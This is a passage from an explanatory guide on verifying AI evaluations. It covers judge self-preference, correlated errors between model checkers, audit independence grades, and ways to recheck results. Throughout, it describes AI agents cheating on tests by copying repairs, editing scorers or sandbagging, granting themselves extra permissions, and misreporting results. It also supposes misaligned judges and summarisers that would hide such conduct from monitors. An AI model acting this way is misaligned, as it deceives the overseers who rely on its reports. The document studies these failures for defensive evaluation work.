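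A misaligned model could do this on purpose. It could include a phrase its relatives would recognise, or leave out the kind of opportunity they would take. A person could read all 300 situations in 25 hours, at five minutes each, and find many of the faults, but omissions are harder to see. Brook's staff could therefore write the list of opportunities themselves, such as access to backups or control of payments, and ask the model only to fill in the details.

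### Grading the answers

A model that grades its own answers highly may be biased, or the answers may be good. Researchers can test for bias by keeping the text the same and changing only its stated author. If the score rises when the judge is told that a related model wrote the text, quality can't explain the difference.

Anthropic used this method in 2026 because it often asks Claude models to review transcripts of other Claude models. The judges saw records of an agent's work, and in some of them the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions. The judges were told that either Claude or another company's model had produced the record, then scored the agent's safety from 0 to 10. The records came from a model that was not among the judges, regardless of the label.

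Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025, gave measurably better scores to records labelled as Claude's, especially when they were told in the prompt that they were Claude. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points. If Brook's pass mark were 7, a bias of that size would change the verdict only on runs whose correct score was between 6.8 and 7.

The experiment measures whether a judge favours a label, not whether it recognises a related model by its style and favours it without being told which model it is. Researchers had already observed models doing this by 2024. It matters for Brook, which can easily remove the names from its transcripts but not the style.

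Another way to look for favouritism is to give the same work to judges from different companies. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond fabrication*, using a benchmark in which nine AI research agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 recent scientific papers. The benchmark's official judge, GPT-6 Astra, had checked all 135 submissions for research integrity, for example whether the paper described the experiments the agent had actually run, and passed only 21. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the 135 submissions with the same instructions and criteria.

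| Developer of the research agents | Submissions | Criteria failed, according to GPT-6 Astra | Criteria failed, according to Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

When they graded the same 30 submissions, Claude passed 12 and GPT-6 Astra passed 6. They agreed on 22, and Claude alone passed seven of the other eight. Each judge largely repeated its own verdicts when it graded the same work again, so the difference wasn't random noise. Without knowing which model was the judge, a reader can't tell how strict the standard behind a pass rate was.

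The evidence of favouritism is much weaker. In percentage points, Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, at 8.6, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. In relative terms, Claude was more lenient towards OpenAI's agents, lowering their failure rate by about 63%, compared with about 51% for Anthropic's. The two set-ups also differed in their software and file access, so the model may not account for the whole difference.

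Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first and the open-weight agents last. This makes it less likely that favouritism alone explains why GPT-6 Astra ranked OpenAI's first, though 30 submissions are too few to be sure.

A misaligned judge could even pass a related model's bad behaviour on purpose. People usually check a judge by grading a sample by hand and comparing the results. Anthropic did something similar when it used Opus 4.5 to rate how closely answers followed a government's official position, and found that the ratings generally captured the trend. This check can catch a judge that is too lenient everywhere, but it will probably miss one that is lenient only on a few important runs, unless the sample includes them.

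### Anthropic's index of its own automation

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude does. The estimate depends almost entirely on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

The ratings use a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4, the level that counts as leading, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that the raters worked from internal records, including Slack messages. They put more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above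 and none at AL5.

An honest rater could easily confuse AL3 with AL4, because a Slack message may not show how closely someone directed the work. At least 64% of the work was rated AL3. If one in eight of those tasks belonged at AL4, the true figure would be about 34%, not 26%. Mistakes in the other direction would lower it.

The February figure is somewhat reassuring about the size of the increase. Suppose the same model rated both months by the same rule, and much of February's work was already at AL3. If the model often mistook closely directed work for work that Claude led, the February figure should have been well above 1%. But the records may have changed between the two months. If Claude wrote more of them in August, including descriptions of its own work, those descriptions would have influenced the rating.

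A rater that favoured Claude would probably exaggerate Claude's role, but a misaligned rater might understate it, because a high figure strengthens the case for slowing down. Readers can't detect either bias from the 26% figure alone.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Neither Business Today nor Mint reports a comparison with human ratings, so their readers can't estimate a margin of error for the 26%.

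Outsiders can examine the scale and question whether "leads" is the right word for AL4, but they can't read Anthropic's Slack messages. Embedded evaluators, such as the METR researchers at Anthropic, might be able to. They could draw 200 pieces of work at random, rate them without seeing the model's ratings, and then compare the two sets of ratings. With 200 pieces, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, small enough to distinguish 26% from 15% but not from 22%.

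Human ratings would have problems too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. The evaluators might do better to ask staff two things, who chose the approach and who found the mistakes, and then assign the level themselves.

### Summarising the transcripts

Few people will read a transcript of several hundred steps if they can read a model's one-paragraph summary instead. The summary may leave out the command that opened the forgotten folder, or repeat the agent's claim that it traced the fault by reading the code. A misaligned summariser could write that the agent "consulted existing files", which would be true but wouldn't tell Brook that the agent had opened that folder.

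People can read very little of this material. In Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, Raj reports, an automatic system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 reach a person. Business Today reports that one or two in every 1,000 transcripts are flagged, so a person sees roughly one in every one or two million.

Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts showed serious misbehaviour. People who read 50 at random would have about a 5% chance of seeing any of these. They need the automatic ranking to find them, but they will miss whatever it ranks too low.

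Brook has only 500 transcripts, so it can require the summariser to quote the steps behind each statement, then check those steps in the transcript. Quotations don't help staff find what a summary leaves out, so Brook's staff should also read some complete transcripts whose summaries included nothing unusual.

### Drafting the report

Suppose a model drafts Brook's first report and writes that the agent succeeded in 64% of the long tasks. Brook's files show that the agent succeeded in 64% of all tasks, but only 40% of the long ones. An editor who searches the files for "64%" will find it and may accept the claim.

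Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the typical error in papers by AI research agents was to report a number from a different experiment, measure or run. They had people trace 256 numbers from 18 submissions to the benchmark back to the agents' files. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, the annotators traced 158 to the right result and 47 only to a different experiment, measure or run. They found no source for the remaining six.

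About a quarter of the reported results lacked support, though this is only a rough guide to the papers as a whole because the researchers deliberately oversampled numbers that looked easy to verify. After correcting for this oversampling, they estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers were values from the files reported as something else. For example, agents had reported a standard deviation as an average, and a rival method's score as their own method's. One paper gave 1.57 as a multiplier in a quantum-computing result, but the only 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds.

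These look more like careless reporting than fabrication. The official judge's verdicts also suggest this, since it gave failing marks on 52% of the criteria about whether the paper matched the code, but on only 1% of those about whether the agent had written results directly into its program. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320.

Checking only that a number appears somewhere in the files is nearly useless, because it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also considers context, without using a language model. It finds every entry in the files that matches a reported number, then scores how many words the entry's label shares with the sentence or table cell containing the number. It repeats this with up to ten slightly different values. It certifies the number only if the overlap is large enough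 and the reported number scores higher than all the altered ones.

The checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable. It also failed to certify many correct numbers, so a failure is a reason to look more closely, not evidence of a mistake. Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same evidence as the annotators, recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker.

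The checker's results also revealed a weakness in the official judge. The judge gave an agent based on Opus 5.5 nearly the same integrity score as the benchmark's second-best agent, but the checker could certify only 14% of the Opus 5.5 agent's numbers, compared with 63% of the other agent's. The judge examined only a few headline numbers in each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the Opus 5.5 agent reported those correctly and was careless with the rest, though they would need more human labels to confirm this.

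The study covers one benchmark in the physical and computational sciences, and both annotators were on the research team. The agents also wrote these papers alone, whereas a company's staff would edit a system card. The error rates may therefore not apply to Brook's report, but Brook could make the same kind of error.

A misaligned model could exploit this kind of error, because one real number in the wrong place looks like an honest slip. A series of errors may reveal a bias, because honest slips should make the agent look better about as often as worse. If 18 of 20 errors favoured the agent, chance would be a poor explanation, since 20 fair coin tosses give at least 18 heads only about once in 5,000 tries. The bias could still come from Alder's hopes, which the model might pick up from its instructions, so the pattern would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove misalignment.

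### Why system cards may get worse first

Some critics expect system cards to deteriorate while models are only barely able to write them, because the drafts will look good enough that people stop checking them. Staff don't rely on a model that writes obviously bad reports, and relying on one that writes good reports does little harm.

If staff let a model supply more of a system card's figures as it improves, the number of wrong figures can rise before it falls. Suppose a card contains 1,000 figures and nobody checks the ones the model supplies. If the model gets 20% of its figures wrong, the staff notice and let it supply only ten, so two wrong figures get into the card. A better model gets 3% wrong, so the staff let it supply 900, and 27 are wrong. Once the error rate falls to 0.1%, the model can supply all 1,000 and only one will be wrong.

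The critics also expect developers to keep more of their research secret and to have stronger reasons to mislead as the risks grow. Both problems would remain even if people, rather than models, wrote the cards. But models let developers repeat experiments and analyse more transcripts than before, and developers may take more care as the cards become more important. The critics' prediction is plausible but untested. Someone with access to the developer's files could test it by tracing a sample of figures in each new card to its source.

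### What models catch that people miss

For the first report, Brook's staff read only 20 of the 320 successful transcripts and missed all 16 with copied repairs. A random sample of 20 would contain one of those 16 on average. Suppose the staff had asked a model to read all 320, and it flagged 80% of the transcripts with copied repairs and 5% of the honest ones. They would have had 28 flagged transcripts to read, about 13 with copied repairs and 15 honest. Reading those would have taken little more time than reading the original 20.

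CAISI searched for cheating in roughly this way. Models can also help people catch labeling errors. In the study of misattributed numbers, a review with an AI assistant found four labels that broke the annotators' written rules. A second annotator, working separately, had already chosen the corrected label in all four cases. Alfaqeeh and colleagues disclose that they also used Claude to help with analysis code and drafting, so their paper depends on some of the practices it studies.

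Models can also criticise a finished report. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, review the alignment findings. Anthropic published the comments, which included the unflattering observation that the evaluators had worked under time pressure.

Brook can use even a model it doesn't fully trust to find suspicious runs, as long as its staff don't treat the other 292 transcripts as clean. If the model flags an honest run, Brook loses a few minutes reading the transcript, but if it clears a dishonest one, nobody may ever open that transcript.

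## How much does a second check add if the checkers share the same weaknesses?

In Brook's search for copied repairs, a model read all 320 successful transcripts and missed 20% of the 16 dishonest ones, or about three. Brook could ask a second model to read the transcripts that the first one cleared. If the second model also misses 20% of copied repairs, it might still find most of those three, or it might find none because it overlooks the same things.

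Goldman describes an extreme case of this problem, in which a guru's followers believe whatever he believes. A layperson who hears an opinion from the guru and a hundred followers has no more evidence for it than if only the guru had said it. Likewise, a rumour becomes no more credible when another person repeats it uncritically. Goldman's test compares how likely a second expert is to agree with the first when the first is right and when the first is wrong. If agreement is equally likely in both cases, it adds no evidence.

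Most second opinions are somewhere in between. Suppose the bank's compliance officer is 80% sure of Brook's conclusion, and another evaluator, Dale, then agrees. Dale would endorse a correct conclusion 90% of the time. If Dale would endorse a wrong one 30% of the time, she should now be about 92% sure. If that figure is 60%, she should be about 86% sure, and if it is 90%, she should still be 80% sure.

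*When experts disagree* (2006) objects that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that his formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. One possible exception is a follower who chose a guru for the guru's good record. This follower is somewhat more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right, so his agreement adds a little evidence.

### Twenty-seven programs

Checkers can also fail together without following each other's judgments. Engineers proposed N-version programming in 1978 to make software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. This works well if the versions fail independently, because two of them would then rarely fail on the same input.

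In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of an older, heavily tested program.

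Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded more than 99% of the time. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. Even if every program had failed 1% of the time, the chance of this happening in a million tests would have been less than one in 5,000 if the failures were independent. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes the study's conclusion that a model of independent failures "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level", at least for this problem.

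Knight and Leveson suspected that people working separately make similar mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the programmers which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Suppose, for example, that two checkers always catch the easy half of all faults, but each misses 40% of the hard half. Each misses 20% overall. Even if their misses on the hard faults are independent, both miss 16% of those, or 8% of all faults. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give only 4%.

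Some earlier experiments assumed that an output was correct if two versions agreed on it, so they could not detect errors that both versions shared. Disagreement is more useful, because at least one version must be wrong. The Airbus A310's flight controls used two programs, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Brook could similarly read every transcript on which its two models disagree.

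Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that the idea has become popular again because language models write programs cheaply. Brook could ask a model for three scorers and take a majority vote. But because the same model wrote all three, they may all mishandle a crashed run in the same way.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose two checkers each miss a fault with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is r. Their misses are independent when r is 0, and they always miss the same faults when r is 1.

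Score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The chance that both miss is the average of the two scores multiplied together, which equals the product of their averages, p², plus their covariance. The covariance is r times the two standard deviations. Each standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p), so:

Chance that both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)

In Brook's case, each model misses 20% of copied repairs (p = 0.2), so the first model misses 20 out of 100. The second catches 16 of those 20 if the two models' misses are independent (r = 0), which leaves four that both miss. It catches eight if r = 0.5, leaving 12, and none if r = 1, leaving all 20.

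A less accurate second checker can therefore be the better choice. If Brook replaced the second model with a tired employee who misses 40% of copied repairs, but whose misses are unrelated to the first model's, only 8% would get past both, compared with 12% for the two similar models.

Shared weaknesses also make a search look more complete than it was. Suppose each model finds 80 of 100 copied repairs. Brook doesn't know there are 100, but it can estimate the total from the overlap, as ecologists do when they catch and recatch animals. If the models work independently, both find the same 64 transcripts, and the estimate is 80 × 80 / 64 = 100. At r = 0.5, the overlap rises to 72 and the estimate falls to 89. Together the models have found 88, so Brook would conclude that about one remains when there are 12.

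For more than two checkers, statisticians use a formula from survey research. The average of n independent votes becomes steadier as n grows. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the variance of that average is 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would be with independent votes. The n checkers are therefore worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent checkers

Nine checkers at r = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent checkers. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and the total stays below two however many are added.

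### Panels of model judges

Evaluators sometimes have several models grade the same work and take the majority verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

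The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% predicted for independent judges. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, an error rate of 9.1%. Kohli calculated that this rate would be about 0.02% if the judges' errors were independent.

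Other researchers have found similar results for judges of product labels for online shops (*SynthAVE*, 2026) and for judges that choose the better of two answers (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026).

| Source | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 model and prompt combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

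A panel can still be worth having. In *SynthAVE* it outperformed every individual judge, although in two of Kohli's other datasets the best judge clearly beat the panel.

It is less clear how much an evaluator gains by choosing judges from different companies. In Kohli's main test, judges from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, barely above the 0.39 for judges from different families. The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. *SynthAVE* reports a larger difference, 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. At *SynthAVE*'s correlations, if each judge missed 20% of faults, two judges from the same family would both miss about 12.5% of faults, and two from different families would both miss about 9.4%. That is an improvement, but two independent judges would both miss only 4%.

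Asking the judges to reason before answering didn't help either. Kohli found that it raised the average correlation to 0.46, perhaps because the models reasoned in similar ways.

People do better than the models in Kohli's comparison, where ten human labels are worth an estimated four to six independent ones. But Kohli counted the human majority as correct, so the comparison misses any mistake that most people made and may understate how often people go wrong together. Some items were also ambiguous, but that doesn't explain the whole result, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent judges on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

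Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, relied more on agreement between judges. Human raters often disagree about how well models give emotional support, so they treated agreement among five families of judges as one certificate that their test was reliable. They also found that scores varied about 15 times as much when they changed the judge as when the same judge repeated its work, which is a good reason not to count a second run of the same judge as confirmation. But the five families could agree because they share a mistaken idea of good emotional support, and comparing them with one another can't rule that out.

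### Grading an audit's independence

Auditing rules usually treat a reviewer as either independent or not. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading independence from 0 to 3 on three scales.

The first scale covers who controls the auditor. An agent or team that reviews itself gets 0, another team in the same company gets 1, a separate organisation that the audited company pays gets 2, and an auditor that has enforceable access and is appointed and paid by a third party gets 3. The second scale covers components the auditor shares with the audited system, such as the model, tools and safeguards. An auditor built on the same model and tools gets 0, and one that shares no learned component gets 3. If the companies won't disclose their components, the grade can't exceed 1. The third scale covers who could have altered the evidence.

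The lowest grade on any scale sets the overall grade, because a strong result on one scale can't make up for a failure on another. An honest auditor appointed by a regulator may still miss whatever the audited company's model misses if it uses that model to do the audit. If Brook used Alder's agent to judge Alder's agent, with no separate check by Brook's staff, the audit would get 0 even if Brook had refused Alder's money.

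The first scale is rather coarse for a case like Brook's, because an organisation paid by the audited company scores 2 whether the fee is 1% or 40% of the organisation's income. METR doesn't fit neatly anywhere, since it takes no payment from developers but has no enforceable right of access.

Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the grades with an agent that checks invoices. The company's internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family to repeat the checks, with ordinary logs from the provider as evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that this audit would catch and report 5.9% of the faults the first agent missed, counting only the types of fault that the logs could reveal.

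**The 5.9% is calculated from assumed parameters, not measured.** Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a cause common to both agents. This implies a correlation of about 0.89 between the agents' misses, so the second agent catches 9.9% of what the first one missed. They also assume that the human team reports 60% of what its agent catches, which reduces the 9.9% to 5.9%. When they varied the common share and the reporting rate within ranges they considered plausible, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. They warn against reading any of these figures as a detection rate for a real system. The calculation also leaves out faults that the human team finds itself.

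Under the same assumptions, an outside firm that uses the audited company's model family catches 8.9% of the faults it is worst at catching, while an internal team with different models and tamper-evident records catches 51.6%. This suggests that using a different model may matter more than using a different employer, but it depends on how honestly the internal team reports. If the team reported only a tenth of what it found, its figure would fall to 8.6%, slightly below the outside firm's.

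Letting the lowest grade decide also has a weakness, which that internal team illustrates. The team gets 1 for control and 3 on the other two scales, so it fails the proposed minimum of 2 on each scale for high-risk systems. In the model, though, it catches more than an audit that gets 2 on each scale (51.6% against 45.8%). A 2 for control may not be worth the same as a 2 for components. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this and want auditors to publish all three grades.

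Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that the share of faults missed by pairs of checkers doesn't determine how many a larger group would miss. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faults and any two of them both miss about 5%. If most of that overlap consists of faults that no reviewer of this kind could see, nine reviewers together would still miss about 4.6%. If the faults merely vary in difficulty, nine would miss only about 0.9%. Brook would have to test at least three checkers together to distinguish these cases, because the results for pairs would be the same in both.

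### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison.

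Much of the work relied on Claude. A Claude-based agent invented situations and played the users, producing thousands of conversations. Claude Opus 4 scored them, usually without being told which model it was scoring. Claude also wrote summaries, and Anthropic's staff then read some of the material.

OpenAI's models were checked by a different model family under a different company's control. For the two Claude models, one Claude model questioned another and a third scored the answers. Hiding the names prevents favouritism based on names, but it doesn't help if Claude models share a blind spot. If none of them recognised some subtle form of flattery, the judge would miss it in every model, and the Claude models might well be the ones that used it most.

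A bias towards Claude would not easily explain the main results. OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better on most tests, which is the opposite of what such a bias would produce. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, mainly because they cooperated with harmful requests. Some examples involved advice on planning terrorist attacks, which a human reader can recognise as harmful without Claude's help.

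However, a second Claude-based agent that was free to choose its own lines of attack found no advantage for o3 over the Claude models. An auditor's setup can evidently change its findings even when the model family stays the same.

The exercise produced much weaker evidence about deception. The auditing agent often struggled to set up the complicated situations, and the judge often struggled to follow the consequences of the models' actions, so Bowman and colleagues didn't publish those scores. Anthropic had also built the harness for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use mistakes in about 6% of transcripts, almost certainly because the harness didn't use OpenAI's own tool format. Running more conversations would have reduced the random error in the scores but wouldn't have fixed either problem.

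The exchange still added a range of tests that neither company could easily have produced alone, because the two teams had different ideas about what might go wrong. Bowman and colleagues say that no single team can explore all the useful ideas.

### How related models judged Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 relied more heavily on models related to the one being tested. Opus 4.7, its predecessor, summarised transcripts from Opus 4.8's training and scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's written principles. Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests also carried out about 2,600 automated investigations.

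A critic of the system card argued that agreement among these models might show only that the Claude family is consistent. Anthropic had acknowledged that some scores might reflect Opus 4.7's biases, but pointed to its test of whether judges favour work labelled as Claude's. That test can't detect errors the models share.

Suppose training taught both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 that an agent needn't mention a failed check if a later one succeeded. Opus 4.8 would leave such failures out of its reports, and Opus 4.7 would not flag the omissions when reviewing those reports.

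The criticism doesn't show that Anthropic's conclusions were wrong. AISI and the testing company Andon Labs also examined the model. Both ran some tests of their own, and they repeated some tests similar to Anthropic's on a smaller set of situations. Nobody has measured how strongly Claude models' errors correlate when they audit one another for misalignment, so the results from Kohli's panel are only a rough guide.

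Anthropic could measure the effect of using judges from the same model family. Staff could rescore a random 200 of the 2,600 investigations, both by hand and with another company's model, and read every case in which the verdicts differed. If the rescoring rarely found anything the Claude judges had missed, the shared model family would matter much less.

### When human evaluators fail together

Brook and Dale might employ different people and still make the same mistake. If both used the airline tests in which Kirgis and colleagues found 25 faulty tasks out of 50, wrong answer keys would distort both results. If Dale borrowed Brook's sandbox, it would contain the same forgotten folder. Knight and Leveson carefully corrected the specification shared by all 27 programs beforehand, since a mistake in it could have made every program wrong in the same way.

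Being paid by the same developer tends to push evaluators' judgement calls in the same direction. If the evaluators Brook and Dale both depended on the developer Alder for future work, each might sincerely decide that none of ten borderline safety runs was a leak, and Cedar would see two matching reports. Cedar would learn more from a third evaluator if Alder had never paid that evaluator.

Evaluators can also share false information from the developer. If Anthropic had given four evaluators the mistaken answer it first gave METR about training pressure on the chain of thought, and none had asked further, all four might have relied too much on a clean chain of thought. METR's follow-up question was more useful than three extra reports based on the same answer would have been.

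*Value of independence between experts* argues that groups are less likely to accept an error when their members bring a wider range of critical viewpoints. If Brook has already read the transcripts, Cedar might therefore hire a security specialist to check the sandbox for open files rather than hire a second team to read the transcripts again. The specialist could even talk to Brook first to learn what Brook had checked and then look elsewhere.

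Cedar could also measure how much two evaluators overlap by planting 100 known faults in a set of transcripts. If each evaluator missed 20 faults, and 12 of those were the same, the correlation between their misses would be 0.5. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, though, and Cedar can only plant kinds of fault somebody has already thought of.

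## Which checks can be made without repeating the whole evaluation?

Cedar can't afford another 500 runs, but Brook has kept the transcripts, the code the agent submitted and the harness's logs. Cedar can use these to check parts of the 64% result, and the quickest check takes about two days of reading. Cedar can also rerun some tasks or write new ones while Alder still offers the same version of the agent. Tamper-evident logs, secure hardware and cryptographic proofs only help if Brook and Alder set them up before the first run.

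### Reading a random sample of transcripts

Cedar asks Brook for a numbered set of all its transcripts, then picks numbers at random and reads the matching transcripts. Brook has to commit to the set before it learns which numbers Cedar picked, or it could replace an awkward transcript. It can do this by publishing a hash of the set, which is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a different string.

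Suppose 5% of a large collection of transcripts contain cheating. The chance that n random transcripts are all honest is 0.95^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. Reading 59 random transcripts therefore gives Cedar a 95% chance of including at least one with cheating. In Brook's collection, 16 of the 320 successful transcripts, also 5%, contain copied repairs. Cedar would need to read only 54 of these, because each honest transcript it sets aside raises the share of dishonest ones among the rest.

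Cedar's reader also has to recognise the cheating. If she recognises 60% of cases, she has only a 3% chance of finding one in each random transcript, and she needs 99 transcripts for the same 95% chance. If the agent disguises its cheating so well that she recognises only 5% of cases, she needs about 1,200, and if she can't recognise any, no sample is large enough.

If a sample of 59 transcripts contains no recognisable cheating, Cedar can say with 95% confidence that such cheating affects no more than about 5% of all the transcripts. Lowering that limit to 1% would take a clean sample of 299. But cheating in even 5% of transcripts can be a serious problem. Brook's 16 copied repairs were 5% of the whole collection but 80% of the long successes, so Cedar should sample separately for each claim that the conclusions depend on.

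At 15 minutes each, 59 transcripts take about 15 hours and 99 take about 25.

### Rescoring the stored outputs

To rescore the repairs, Cedar loads the original faulty software onto a clean computer, applies the code the agent submitted, runs the automatic checks and compares the results with Brook's. It can do this for all 500 runs without running the agent again, so the work mainly takes a day or two of somebody's time. The long tasks also need a model judge, and using a different one would show how much the result depends on the judge.

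Rescoring would reveal a scorer that the agent edited during the test, crashes that Brook's program counted as successes, and figures that don't match any output. It would also show how much a mistake affects the success rate. If Cedar disagrees with Brook about 10 of the 500 runs, the rate can't change by more than two percentage points.

Rescoring would not reveal the copied repairs, because those repairs work. It would also repeat any mistake in the automatic checks, so Cedar's staff would need to read some of those checks as well. In the τ-Bench airline tasks, where nine answer keys contradicted the airline's policy, rescoring with the same keys would have produced the same wrong scores.

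### Rerunning some of the tasks

Cedar could instead pick 20 of the 100 tasks at random and run the agent five times on each, with the version, harness and token limit that Brook used. This costs a fifth as much as the full evaluation. Cedar should compare its result with Brook's on the same 20 tasks, since they may be easier or harder than the rest. With 100 runs, chance could easily move a 64% result by nine points in either direction. A rerun of this size could expose an invented figure or a badly misconfigured test, but not a three-point error.

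Many reports don't contain enough information to rerun the evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt format or the maximum answer length. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half of the cases. Different settings could explain many of those disagreements, but readers can't tell when the settings are unpublished.

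The choice of harness can greatly affect a score, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. The test puts a model in unfamiliar games whose rules it has to work out by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. The higher score also cost less to produce, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

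TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much better once the harness retained its reasoning and condensed its conversations.

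The two Astra scores measure the same model under different conditions, so they don't contradict each other. Repeating the Standard run and getting 62.7% again would confirm that score, but wouldn't show how well Astra does when it can keep its reasoning. Many reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. TNW admits that its own coverage did this. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

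Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well agents carry out command-line tasks, provides a closer repetition. A blog post by Vellum, a software vendor, gives Astra's score as 57.7%, apparently from OpenAI's own table. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing company, got 56% when it ran Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness. If every attempt were independent, OpenAI and Artificial Analysis would each have needed about 6,500 attempts for this 1.7-point gap to clearly exceed chance.

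This agreement is good evidence that Astra completes a little under 60% of these tasks. Artificial Analysis didn't build Astra, so it had less reason than OpenAI to overstate its score. But both scores come from the same benchmark, so a leaked answer or a faulty task could have affected them in the same way. Anyone who wants to repeat the test also needs the exact version of the model, because Artificial Analysis later listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%.

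### Adding secret tasks

Cedar can write 20 new tasks of the same kind as Brook's and keep them secret. It asks engineers to try some tasks from both sets to check that the sets are about equally hard, then runs the agent on both in the same harness. If the agent gets 64% on Brook's tasks and 40% on Cedar's, it may have seen Brook's tasks in training, or Alder may have trained it on very similar ones.

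New tasks would also have exposed the copied repairs, since the forgotten folder held no repairs for Cedar's tasks. They would not expose an agent that edits the scorer or stop an agent from sandbagging. Most of the work is in writing the tasks. If a good task takes an engineer two days to write, 20 tasks take 40 days.

Secret tasks can also change what developers train for. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyses this mathematically. In its setup, an evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score, and a developer then trains a model to maximise its expected score. If the evaluator always uses a published list of tasks, the developer does best by training for that list, even if it omits important tasks.

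If the evaluator draws one task at random from a pool that the developer can't see, the developer does best by training for everything it thinks might come up. This may include dangers that the evaluator has never thought of, because the developer doesn't know they are missing from the pool. But the benefit depends on what the developer believes about the pool. If it guesses correctly that the pool contains only short bug fixes, it will train only for those.

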